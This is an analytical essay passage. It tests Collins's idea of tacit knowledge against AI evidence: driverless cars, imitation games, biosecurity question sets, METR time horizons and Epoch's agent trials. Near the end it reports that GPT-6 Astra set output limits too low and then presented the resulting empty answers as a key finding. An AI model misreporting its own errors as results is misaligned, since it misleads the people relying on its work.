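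The results don't refute the part of Collins's position that concerns a community's judgement. The mathematical community had already decided which problems were worth solving, so the AI systems didn't have to. Proving a famous conjecture doesn't show that a system could have picked it out from thousands of dull ones. Tests in which AI agents have to choose their own research direction are better evidence of whether they can make such choices.

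### Driverless cars and the police

Traffic is a more direct test, because Collins used it to illustrate collective knowledge and called its conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans". Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has calculated that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the reduction as 82%, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists, but advises some caution about the method.

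In an independent study covering about 50 million miles of their driving, Waymo's cars also crashed less often than human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. In response, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, having offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

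Waymo had made such mistakes before. ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports that the company had recalled more than 3,800 cars after its vehicles entered highway construction zones at least 13 times. The department had also imposed restrictions after incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that safety problems had now halted the company's freeway rides for the second time in 2026.

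Waymo's cars have evidently learned enough of the conventions of the road, or found enough ways to do without them, to make Collins's "unknowable" wrong for most driving. It would be hard to drive 271 million miles among pedestrians, cyclists and impatient commuters while knowing nothing about how they behave. But the crash record doesn't show that the cars understand the conventions. Many human crashes happen because the driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a computer can avoid those without knowing what other people expect. A car could therefore have an excellent safety record and still confuse other road users.

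The traffic break fits his account much better. A human driver who has never seen one can tell from the patrol car and how everyone else is behaving that overtaking would be a bad idea. Both kinds of trouble are familiar from 2014, when detours and traffic police made Google's experimental car, Waymo's forerunner, call for human help. Twelve years later, after an enormous amount of practice, similar situations got the cars banned from California's freeways.

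Still, if collective knowledge were the main obstacle, we would expect more trouble on city streets, where drivers constantly have to work out what other people intend. The ban covers freeways, where there are no pedestrians and drivers rarely negotiate who goes first. Waymo's cars may have had less practice there, and higher speeds give a regulator more reason to act on each mistake. The 13 entries are also hard to interpret without knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes by mistake.

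Rarity could explain much of this without appeal to communities. Closures and traffic breaks make up a tiny share of driving, so a car that learns from examples will have seen relatively few. Someone could also state the missing rule in a sentence, such as "never overtake a patrol car that is holding back traffic", which would make the knowledge relational. Road crews could also send the position of every closure to the cars, which would then need no judgement about cones.

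Waymo's next fix should help distinguish these explanations. If the cars stop entering closures and drive correctly behind the highway patrol, they probably lacked some examples or a few rules. Collins would have a stronger case if they followed the new rules perfectly but failed at the next improvised arrangement, such as a farmer directing traffic around a loose cow.

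## Talking like an expert without doing the work

People can learn to talk like the experts in a field without being able to do their work. After years of coffee and conference dinners with gravitational-wave physicists, Collins could discuss their detectors with them, but he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus. A language model without a robot is in much the same position in a laboratory, and many tests of models' knowledge of laboratory work consist of written questions.

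Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call the ability to do the work of a field contributory expertise. According to American Scientist, they define it as having enough skill and tacit knowledge to take a full part in the activity. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to do the work. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places it between stated facts and bodily skill.

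Talking like an expert takes much more than picking up jargon. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project. Collins was defending a scientist who thought it too early to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish replied that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced the noise almost as far as necessary, and that the extra length would do the rest. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which sends laser light back through the instrument to strengthen the beam. It had not, although the large detectors would need it. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could introduce new noise, but called this a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental problem.

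Collins invites readers to guess the question he asked next before they read on. He argues that anyone who can't guess it has less interactional expertise than he had, however well they followed the explanation. Someone who had memorised every fact in the conversation might still not have thought of the question.

### The physicists who could not spot the sociologist

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins tested himself with an imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to a member of a group and to someone pretending to be one. One gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and a second answered them by email, as did Collins. Nine more physicists in the field then read both sets of answers without names and had to say which were Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

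The news agency story *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gives the same verdicts, but other retellings differ. Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, reports that seven judges chose Collins, one chose the physicist and one was undecided. Collins passes in both versions. Rivelles also gives some of the questions, which were far from trivial. One was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky.

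The rules favoured Collins, as he and Evans acknowledge. The questions could not involve mathematics, and nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on technical substance. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Evans, objects that one mathematical problem would have exposed him. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists don't do mathematics in meetings or when they judge grant proposals, and that many need none at all. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to the job.

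That is a good objection if the test is supposed to show that Collins knew as much as a physicist, but he and Evans wanted to show only that he understood the field well enough for technical discussion. The reviewer doubted this too, and thought a physicist from another specialism would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with marks instead of a simple choice, which gives some evidence on the point. He answered eight new questions, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer from one to four points without knowing whose it was, so the maximum was 32. These are the average totals:

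| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists judged Collins to be nearly as good as they were and much better than scientists who worked down the corridor. So a physics degree helped less than the reviewer thought, at least for answering questions like these. It would help more with checking a paper's calculations. The samples are tiny, and Collins designed the test himself.

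The last column shows that markers who didn't know the subject gave everybody roughly the same score. Collins concludes that all experts look alike to the public. An AI benchmark has the same weakness if its graders, human or machine, lack the expertise it is meant to measure.

### What Collins had forgotten

By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much expertise he had lost. One test question was what noise a detector avoids by being underground. He answered that it was mainly wind, because moving air changes in density, which changes its gravitational pull on the mirrors. When he marked the physicists' answers, he thought they had all got it wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that wind had little effect and that tiny ripples in the ground were a more serious problem.

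People with interactional expertise therefore fall out of date unless they keep talking to practitioners, and they may not notice. The same can happen to a language model after its training cutoff. Internet access helps if somebody has published the change. In this case, the new explanation was in a review article by 2011, so a model with a search tool might well have found it.

Collins minded more that he no longer knew many of the people in the field. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days, sent by 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. When he didn't know the senders, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take what they wrote. He could fill the gaps in his physics with a short conversation, but he thought it would take years to learn who was careful,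 who was biased and who was worth ignoring.

Collins's score of 25 barely reflected his loss of collective tacit knowledge, and he says the test underestimated how far his expertise had worn away. The eight questions had answers that a specialist could mark right or wrong, and none asked whose email to believe, so he could still do well on a written test without that knowledge.

### Does fluent talk need a body?

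The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would not have expected a machine even to talk fluently about technical subjects. From the 1960s on, he argued that a computer could not have human-like intelligence without a body that let it move around and experience the world as people do. On this view, we understand what a chair is partly because our knees bend and we get tired.

Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet according to Sacks she spoke fluently and could discuss a world she had hardly been able to touch. If she could learn to talk about chairs, a speaker does not seem to need ordinary experience of sitting on them.

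Collins thought each of them was half right. He argued that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, since creatures that couldn't sit would have no reason to talk about chairs. But an individual member can learn the language without having the usual body. He imagined a lion cub that had the potential to converse and was brought up among people. It would learn to recognise and talk about chairs because its friends sat on them, even though its own legs weren't suited to sitting on one.

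The philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that this gave her enough to build on. *On interactional expertise* (Selinger and Mix, 2004) argues more generally that Collins misunderstands what it is to have a body. Collins replied that if so little body is enough, people must learn from conversation nearly everything practical that they talk about.

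Madeleine's case alone is unlikely to settle the dispute. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks is not a reliable source for this purpose, because he was interested in something else. They therefore turned the idea into a bold conjecture, the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone with only interactional expertise can, in principle, become so fluent that no test using only language could distinguish them from a practitioner.

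Collins and Evans tested their hypothesis in imitation games with blind people, expecting it to fail. Blind people pretended to be sighted while sighted people questioned them, and then the two groups swapped roles. The blind players were much better at pretending. The theory predicts this, since blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time listening to talk about blindness. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports similar experiments, in which people who were well socialised in a group's language were indistinguishable from full members. Collins and Evans have since said that the hypothesis needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

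So far this counts against Dreyfus, but Collins never meant it as support for AI. He agreed with Lenat that a speaker could do without most of a body, and still held that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could raise them in a society. He thought interactional expertise came from long conversation with practitioners, and wrote in 2004 that one could learn to pass a Turing test about cycling by spending enough time talking with cyclists. Language models were instead trained mostly on written text, including what cyclists had written.

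Neither Collins nor Dreyfus had allowed for how much a machine could get from records of other people's skill. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, identify this gap in Dreyfus's argument about chess. Dreyfus was more careful than the usual story suggests. He accepted from the start that a computer could play chess in principle, but he had doubts about practice, because a computer could not search every possible game and experts could not state their skill as rules for narrowing the search. Besides searching, however, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave extra weight to moves that had worked in them, so it could use the grandmasters' judgement without anybody having to explain it.

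A language model does something similar with talk. The people who wrote its training data had bodies, and their writing reflects that. This fits Collins's claim about individuals rather well, and he seems to have been wrong only about how a newcomer could learn the language.

### Rock climbers and Finns

Researchers have now put language models through imitation games like the one Collins played. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) tested whether a model could pass as a rock climber among climbers. The model knew the slang and the facts, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This gives Dreyfus some support, because fear on a rock face is a bodily experience. The failure may also reflect the written record, since climbers have probably written a great deal about fear, but perhaps in a more dramatic style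 than they use with each other.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, then asked ChatGPT 5.2 to pass as an ordinary person in Finnish, which they expected to be harder. Finnish makes up a small share of models' training data, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In an earlier game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as members of the majority. Segersven and Henttonen registered in advance their prediction that Finnish judges would identify the model more often than chance.

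Thirty-six people finished the game. Each sent questions to two hidden respondents, a person and the model, and said after each pair of answers which one was human. The researchers gave the model the same description of the game that the people received and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it to play. They also told it to match the length of the human's answers.

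They scored the judges with an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means the judges were always right, and guessing would produce a ratio of 0. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. That gives a ratio of 0.03, so the prediction failed. Collins's first test gives −0.22, because none of his nine judges were right and two were wrong.

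This doesn't show that the model was exactly as convincing as a Finn. With 36 judges, the true ratio could plausibly be from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end the judges would be right roughly twice as often as wrong. A model "passes" here if the researchers fail to find a difference, so a small sample makes passing easier.

The judges relied heavily on language, such as slang and typing errors, and these judgements scored −0.35, worse than guessing. One judge decided a respondent was human because of a missing comma and a word equivalent to "gonna". Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes (0.14), or for known weaknesses of language models (0.29). Looking for signs of a body in a physical place, which Dreyfus would have recommended, scored 0.00, but judges did this in only 14 of the 178 rounds, too few to support a firm conclusion.

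Passing as a Finn for five questions is a much easier test than Barish's. But colloquial Finnish follows unwritten conventions, which are part of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. The judges took command of it as proof that someone was Finnish, and the model had learned enough of it to mislead them.

### Questions meant for people who have done the work

Safety researchers care about this distinction because a model that had learned the unwritten part of laboratory biology could help people do dangerous work as well as useful work. Developers therefore try to measure that knowledge, and the quickest way is to ask the model questions.

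OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of multiple-choice questions that it built with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The "tacit knowledge" questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that answering one would require knowing people in it or tracking down a paper's authors. The "troubleshooting" questions are meant to have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions themselves and never published them, so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

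Among the PhD-level experts used for comparison, the one at the 80th percentile got 63% right, and the group's consensus answers got 80% right. In August 2025, every model that OpenAI tested scored above 63% but no higher than 80%.

The model card covers three other sets of questions related to practical skill. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures to which a serious error has been added. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options, and 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the baseline. TroubleshootingBench uses 52 procedures that scientists had personally carried out and that are not available online. The scientists wrote three questions about each, describing a mistake and the failed result, and 12 other experts tried to answer them. The last set has 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity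 organisation.

| Question set | Form of answer | Human score | Models in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| SecureBio virology | Multiple choice | 40% (average) | All above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short written answer | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All below 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below |

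These scores are out of date, since models have improved enormously since the summer of 2025. The pattern is still useful because it is not the one that tacitness predicts. The models beat strong experts on questions written to depend on unpublished experience, but fell short of the median expert on serious errors in published procedures. They did well when the right answer was shown to them and badly when they had to produce it. That difference may not fully explain the results, because the question sets also differ in subject and in which humans set the standard.

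A more basic problem with multiple choice is that the answer is among the options, even if nobody had written it down before, so the model only has to recognise it as more plausible than the others. Collins regards recognising a good answer as nearly as strong a sign of understanding as giving one. But recognising an answer is easier than thinking of the detail unprompted, as Collins did with Barish. The TEA laser builders who failed could probably have picked "the lead is too long" from a list of five, but they had to find the fault without a list.

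The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners released in April 2025, makes guessing harder. Its 322 questions combine text with images and cover basic, visual and tacit knowledge that virologists use in the laboratory. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

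Experts did surprisingly badly on TroubleshootingBench, a test of what experts know, perhaps partly because practical knowledge is very local. They had PhDs and years of laboratory experience, but they were answering questions about somebody else's procedure, and even at the 80th percentile they got barely a third right. They were like the two breast cancer laboratories, each of which was expert in its own way of handling cells. A low expert score can also mean that the answer key records one laboratory's habit as if it were a fact. Independent reviewers can catch some of these cases, but not if they share the habit.

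Beating the average expert is therefore less impressive than it sounds. An expert who has worked in three laboratories can't compete on a general examination with a model that has read about thousands and may know a little about each one's habits, but the expert might still be far better in those three.

### Pictures and data

Much of what biologists know shows only when they have something to look at. A biologist who can see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy could hardly tell from a verbal description. Questions with images should therefore test this knowledge better than text-only questions.

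Questions with pictures test more than reading only if the pictures are needed to answer them. OpenAI describes the SecureBio set as a test of troubleshooting "in a multimodal setting", meaning one that includes pictures. Yet gpt-oss-120b, which takes only text, beat the average human. Either OpenAI gave it the questions in a form that didn't need pictures, or a good reader can answer many of them without looking. In both cases the score is evidence about reading. OpenAI seems to agree, since it lists the lack of vision as one reason the model would be of limited use in laboratory work that depends on sight.

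A simple check would be to run every image question with and without its picture. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model's performance depends on seeing the picture. If a model scores 60% with the pictures and 55% without them, its 60% mostly measures what it has read. The same check works for questions that come with data files. A question writer who describes the odd feature of a graph in words has already done the difficult work of noticing it.

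Even a question about a picture depends on choices an experimenter has already made about when to take the photograph and which part of the dish is worth showing. A person at the bench has to make those choices before there is anything to ask about.

### Never tacit, or only talk?

If a model gets nearly everything right on a set of this kind, the knowledge may never have been tacit. It may have been in old theses, supplier manuals and forum posts all along, and experts called it unwritten because they had learned it from a colleague and never looked for it in writing. That would fit the economists' warning about manuals that nobody consults.

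The model might also have inferred the knowledge from records that contain it only implicitly, as GPT-4o did with the tutoring conversations that Cho and colleagues gave it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that a model can itself have tacit knowledge, in a sense taken from the philosopher Martin Davies, if rules that the network never represents explicitly have a causal effect on what it does. Collins means something different by the term, and a model could have tacit knowledge of grammar in Davies's sense without knowing anything about a laboratory.

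The other conclusion is that the model has only interactional expertise, meaning that it can talk like a virologist but would be of little use in the lab, just as Collins would have been of little use working on a mirror suspension.

Written scores can't show whether a system has practical ability or only talks like an expert, and if the strong interactional hypothesis is right, they never will. The hypothesis holds that a perfect talker and a perfect practitioner would answer every question equally well, so either could score 100%. A higher score therefore can't refute people who dismiss a high score as "just talk", and people who take a high score as proof of practical ability are making an assumption that the test doesn't check.

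A model that can only talk can also still be a concern, because it might ask a struggling experimenter the right question. Collins and Evans developed the idea of interactional expertise partly to explain how peer reviewers and managers of technical projects do their jobs, where their judgement is useful because other people do the hands-on work.

The two conclusions predict different things outside the examination. If the knowledge was already on record, competent outsiders who have the written sources but nobody to ask should also be able to answer the questions. Test writers could publish these outsiders' scores next to the experts'. If the outsiders match the model, the questions didn't test tacit knowledge. If the outsiders fail and the model succeeds, the model has either found something in the record that human readers can't easily find or learned it in some other way.

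Testing whether a model can only talk like an expert requires people to carry out an experiment with its advice. The experiment should be harmless and notoriously awkward, like the sapphire measurement. Technicians who had never done it would get advice only through text and photographs, some from a practitioner and others from a model that had scored as well as the practitioner on written questions about the experiment. If the practitioner's technicians got a high Q and the model's didn't, the model could only talk like an expert, and its written score would have overstated its ability. If both groups did equally well, the written score would have been a fair guide to the model's usefulness as an adviser.

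Both groups might also fail. The missing skill would then be one that even an expert can't teach by typing, such as the feel of a greased thread, and the result wouldn't be evidence against the model in particular. Trials in which novices work at the bench with AI or with the internet alone already provide part of this comparison. Adding a practitioner who is allowed to help only by typing would show how much of any shortfall is due to the model.

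## Agentic benchmarks and the rival predictors

An agentic benchmark tests whether an AI system can use tools to carry out a task with many steps. A system that can explain how to repair a program but can't repair it might pass a written examination, but it would fail a benchmark that requires the repair. Most agentic benchmarks take place entirely on a computer, so they require little somatic skill. If agents do worst at the tasks people learn mainly from colleagues, a lack of relational or collective tacit knowledge may be the reason.

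But there are at least five other possible predictors. The task may be long, or its result hard to check. The model may have had few examples to learn from, or may lack information that any colleague would have. Or the task may depend on pictures or sound. All of these tend to accompany tacitness. Planning a merger, for example, takes months, nobody can score the plan for years, and the best examples are confidential. If an agent planned mergers badly, any of these could explain why.

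### Fifty steps at 98%

An agent is more likely to fail at a longer task because it has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If it is 98% reliable at each of 50 steps, it succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), even though no step is difficult and everything it needs to know may be in print.

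Small gains in reliability matter a great deal for the same reason. At 99% reliability per step, the agent finishes the 50 steps 61% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish half the time, from 34 steps to 69.

Not all real mistakes are fatal. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% per step, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Task length should therefore reduce success most where mistakes are hard to notice. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

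Games show the opposite. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A run takes hundreds of decisions. If it took 500 and any bad one were fatal, a 90% win rate would require the model to decide correctly 99.98% of the time. It's much more likely that a player can recover from most bad moves.

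A task with one hard step can produce the same 36%. Suppose 49 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and the remaining one succeeds only 38% of the time, perhaps because it needs local knowledge that nobody wrote down. The chance of completing all fifty is again about 36%. A benchmark that reports only whether the agent finished can't distinguish fifty slightly risky steps from one step the agent doesn't know how to do, so researchers have to look at where the attempts went wrong.

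### Time horizons and messiness

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do without help, uses length as its measure of difficulty. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues explained the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

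P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "time horizon", h, is the value of t at which P is one half, so an agent with a horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours.

Horizons have grown very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second number literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published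 in November, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Length also predicts difficulty better in some ranges than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise that way for most lengths, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task was therefore not much harder for a model than a 3-minute one, whereas the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours raised difficulty much more. Something other than length must account for most of the differences in difficulty among tasks of a few minutes.

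In 2025, METR proposed "messiness" as a predictor. Kwa, West and colleagues rated each of their longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no properties, such as whether mistakes were irreversible, whether the agent had to find information, and whether anyone had told it how the result would be scored. After they controlled for task length, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate roughly 8 percentage points lower.

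That result does not clearly support tacitness, because the messiness scale combines explanations we need to separate. Irreversible mistakes make long tasks riskier, a missing scoring rule makes work harder to check, and having to look for information is a matter of context. Only some of the scale's items concern knowledge that is absent from the record. The tasks were also fairly tidy, with an average score of 3.2 and none above 8, while Kwa, West and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents had also been improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which we would not expect if messiness were a lasting barrier.

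### When length does the work of tacitness

Tacitness can easily seem to predict failure in a set of tasks where it has no effect. The numbers in this table are invented. The agent gets each step right 98% of the time, whether or not the step is tacit, and the rows differ only in that more of the highly tacit tasks are long.

| Invented tasks | Short (10 steps) | Long (50 steps) | Overall success |
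|---|---|---|---|
| Low tacitness | 80 tasks, 82% success | 20 tasks, 36% success | 73% |
| High tacitness | 20 tasks, 82% success | 80 tasks, 36% success | 45% |

Within each length group, short or long, the agent does no worse on tasks that require tacit knowledge. The 28-percentage-point gap in the last column comes from differences in task length.

Controlling for task length can hide a real effect of tacit knowledge if length means the time people take, because people often take long over a task when they lack unwritten knowledge. The Glasgow physicists spent months on a sapphire measurement that a colleague could later repeat elsewhere. Controlling for the length of their first attempt would remove part of the tacitness we wanted to measure.

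Kwa, West and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make some real changes to METR's own code, and that the agents' performance fitted the contractors' times much better. The tasks were short for anyone who knew the code. A fair comparison should therefore measure a task's length by the time it takes someone who already knows how to do the job, and treat a newcomer's extra time as a sign of missing knowledge.

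### Checking, examples, context and pictures

Ease of checking matters during a task as well as in training, since an agent that can run a test after each change will catch more of its own mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so we can't learn much about this predictor from them. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic has a similar limit. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but only for clearly defined tasks.

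The amount of training data matters because each example adjusts the network slightly, so common patterns get far more adjustments than rare ones. This is separate from tacitness. An obscure programming language may have a complete manual but only a few hundred programs, while small talk has millions of recorded examples and hardly any written instructions. If a model struggled with the language but managed the small talk, its performance would match the amount of data rather than how tacit the knowledge is.

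Comparing models is some help here, because a task is equally tacit whichever model attempts it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead overall, by 166 to 164. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167. Tacitness can't explain why the order changed. The two companies must have trained their models differently, though the scores don't show whether the difference was in the examples, the practice or something else.

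In some cases, missing context is hardly distinct from tacit knowledge as a predictor of failure. An agent usually starts with a prompt and some files, while an employee of ten years knows which client hates spreadsheets. If nobody has recorded the client's dislike, it is relational tacit knowledge. But it may well be in an email that the agent had no permission to open. The knowledge is then explicit, and the agent would fail even though a low tacitness rating would be correct. Giving the agent access to the mailbox would show which case applies.

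A model can fail at tasks that depend on pictures or sound because it perceives badly, even if it knows what a good result would look like. For instance, a designer may see at once that a label overlaps a line, while the model has only the code that drew them both. If perception is the problem, describing the overlap to the model in words should fix it. If the description doesn't help, the cause is probably something else.

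### Office work in 2023 and 2026

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks designed by senior people at the firm. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The average quality score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 for those who had also been taught to prompt it. The other consultants had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The right answer was reached by 84% of those without AI, 71% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those who had also been taught to prompt it. Yet graders found the answers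 written with AI more coherent, so GPT-4 apparently improved the writing even when the conclusions were wrong.

Tacitness would not have been an obvious way to predict this result. The business problem came with the figures and interviews the consultants needed, while inventing a product and selling people on it seem to depend much more on unwritten skill. Knowing how far to trust an interview is tacit too, but it would be hard to judge it more tacit than creativity without knowing the result. The experiment can't really test any predictor, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a business problem that was beyond GPT-4. They had only one such task, and it measured people working with a model that is now very old.

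Epoch AI's tests of its own work are much closer to what we need, because the agents had to find context, use tools and deliver a finished product. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the requirements it applies to its staff's work. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these requirements. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every product.

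In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples or exercising judgement. Tacitness predicts this order, and so does ease of checking, because a program can check whether code works but not whether a research plan is interesting.

Some of the individual failures are more useful. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Missing context can't easily explain this, because the model had the examples. A general inability to make charts can't easily explain it either, because Epoch had dropped a basic chart task from the test after finding that Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. The model seems to have lacked a sense of what Epoch's readers would want left out. That is a good candidate for collective tacit knowledge, though one chart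 is limited evidence.

Both tacitness and ease of checking would have led us to expect success where GPT-6 Astra made its worst mistake. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set the length limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. People don't need an apprenticeship to learn that a length limit can cut off a model's output, and a program could have counted the empty answers.

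When Hong tested six models in November, even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores fell short of its standard for employees. Since benchmarks often leave out work that is hard to grade, how easily work can be checked could explain this gap between benchmark scores and test results just as well as how much tacit knowledge the work requires.

### Watching a training run and serving a model

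OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how well agents do the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents monitoring training runs for problems succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases. The estimate for the same period was 25% when agents wrote code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users.

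Someone rating the tasks for tacitness from the public record would probably have predicted the reverse of that order. People who monitor training runs have to decide whether a sudden bump in a graph is harmless or the start of an expensive problem, and they seem to learn this by watching many runs with someone more experienced. Serving code, by contrast, has manuals, textbooks and whole open-source programs. A rater inside OpenAI might have disagreed, arguing that the company's serving system is full of undocumented peculiarities. That argument is reasonable, but it is suspect because it is easy to think of after seeing the figures.

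Ease of checking is also a poor predictor here. A program can test whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs, but it may take days to learn what a bump in a monitoring graph means. Task length predicts the order better, if monitoring consists of many brief looks and serving code requires a long series of changes that all have to fit together. Missing context could produce the same order, because a change to the code may break a part of the system that the agent has never seen.

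The 79% may also be less impressive than it looks. Most hours of most training runs are presumably uneventful, so an agent that always reported no problems would often be right. For a fair comparison, we would want to know how often the agents caught real problems and how often they raised false alarms.

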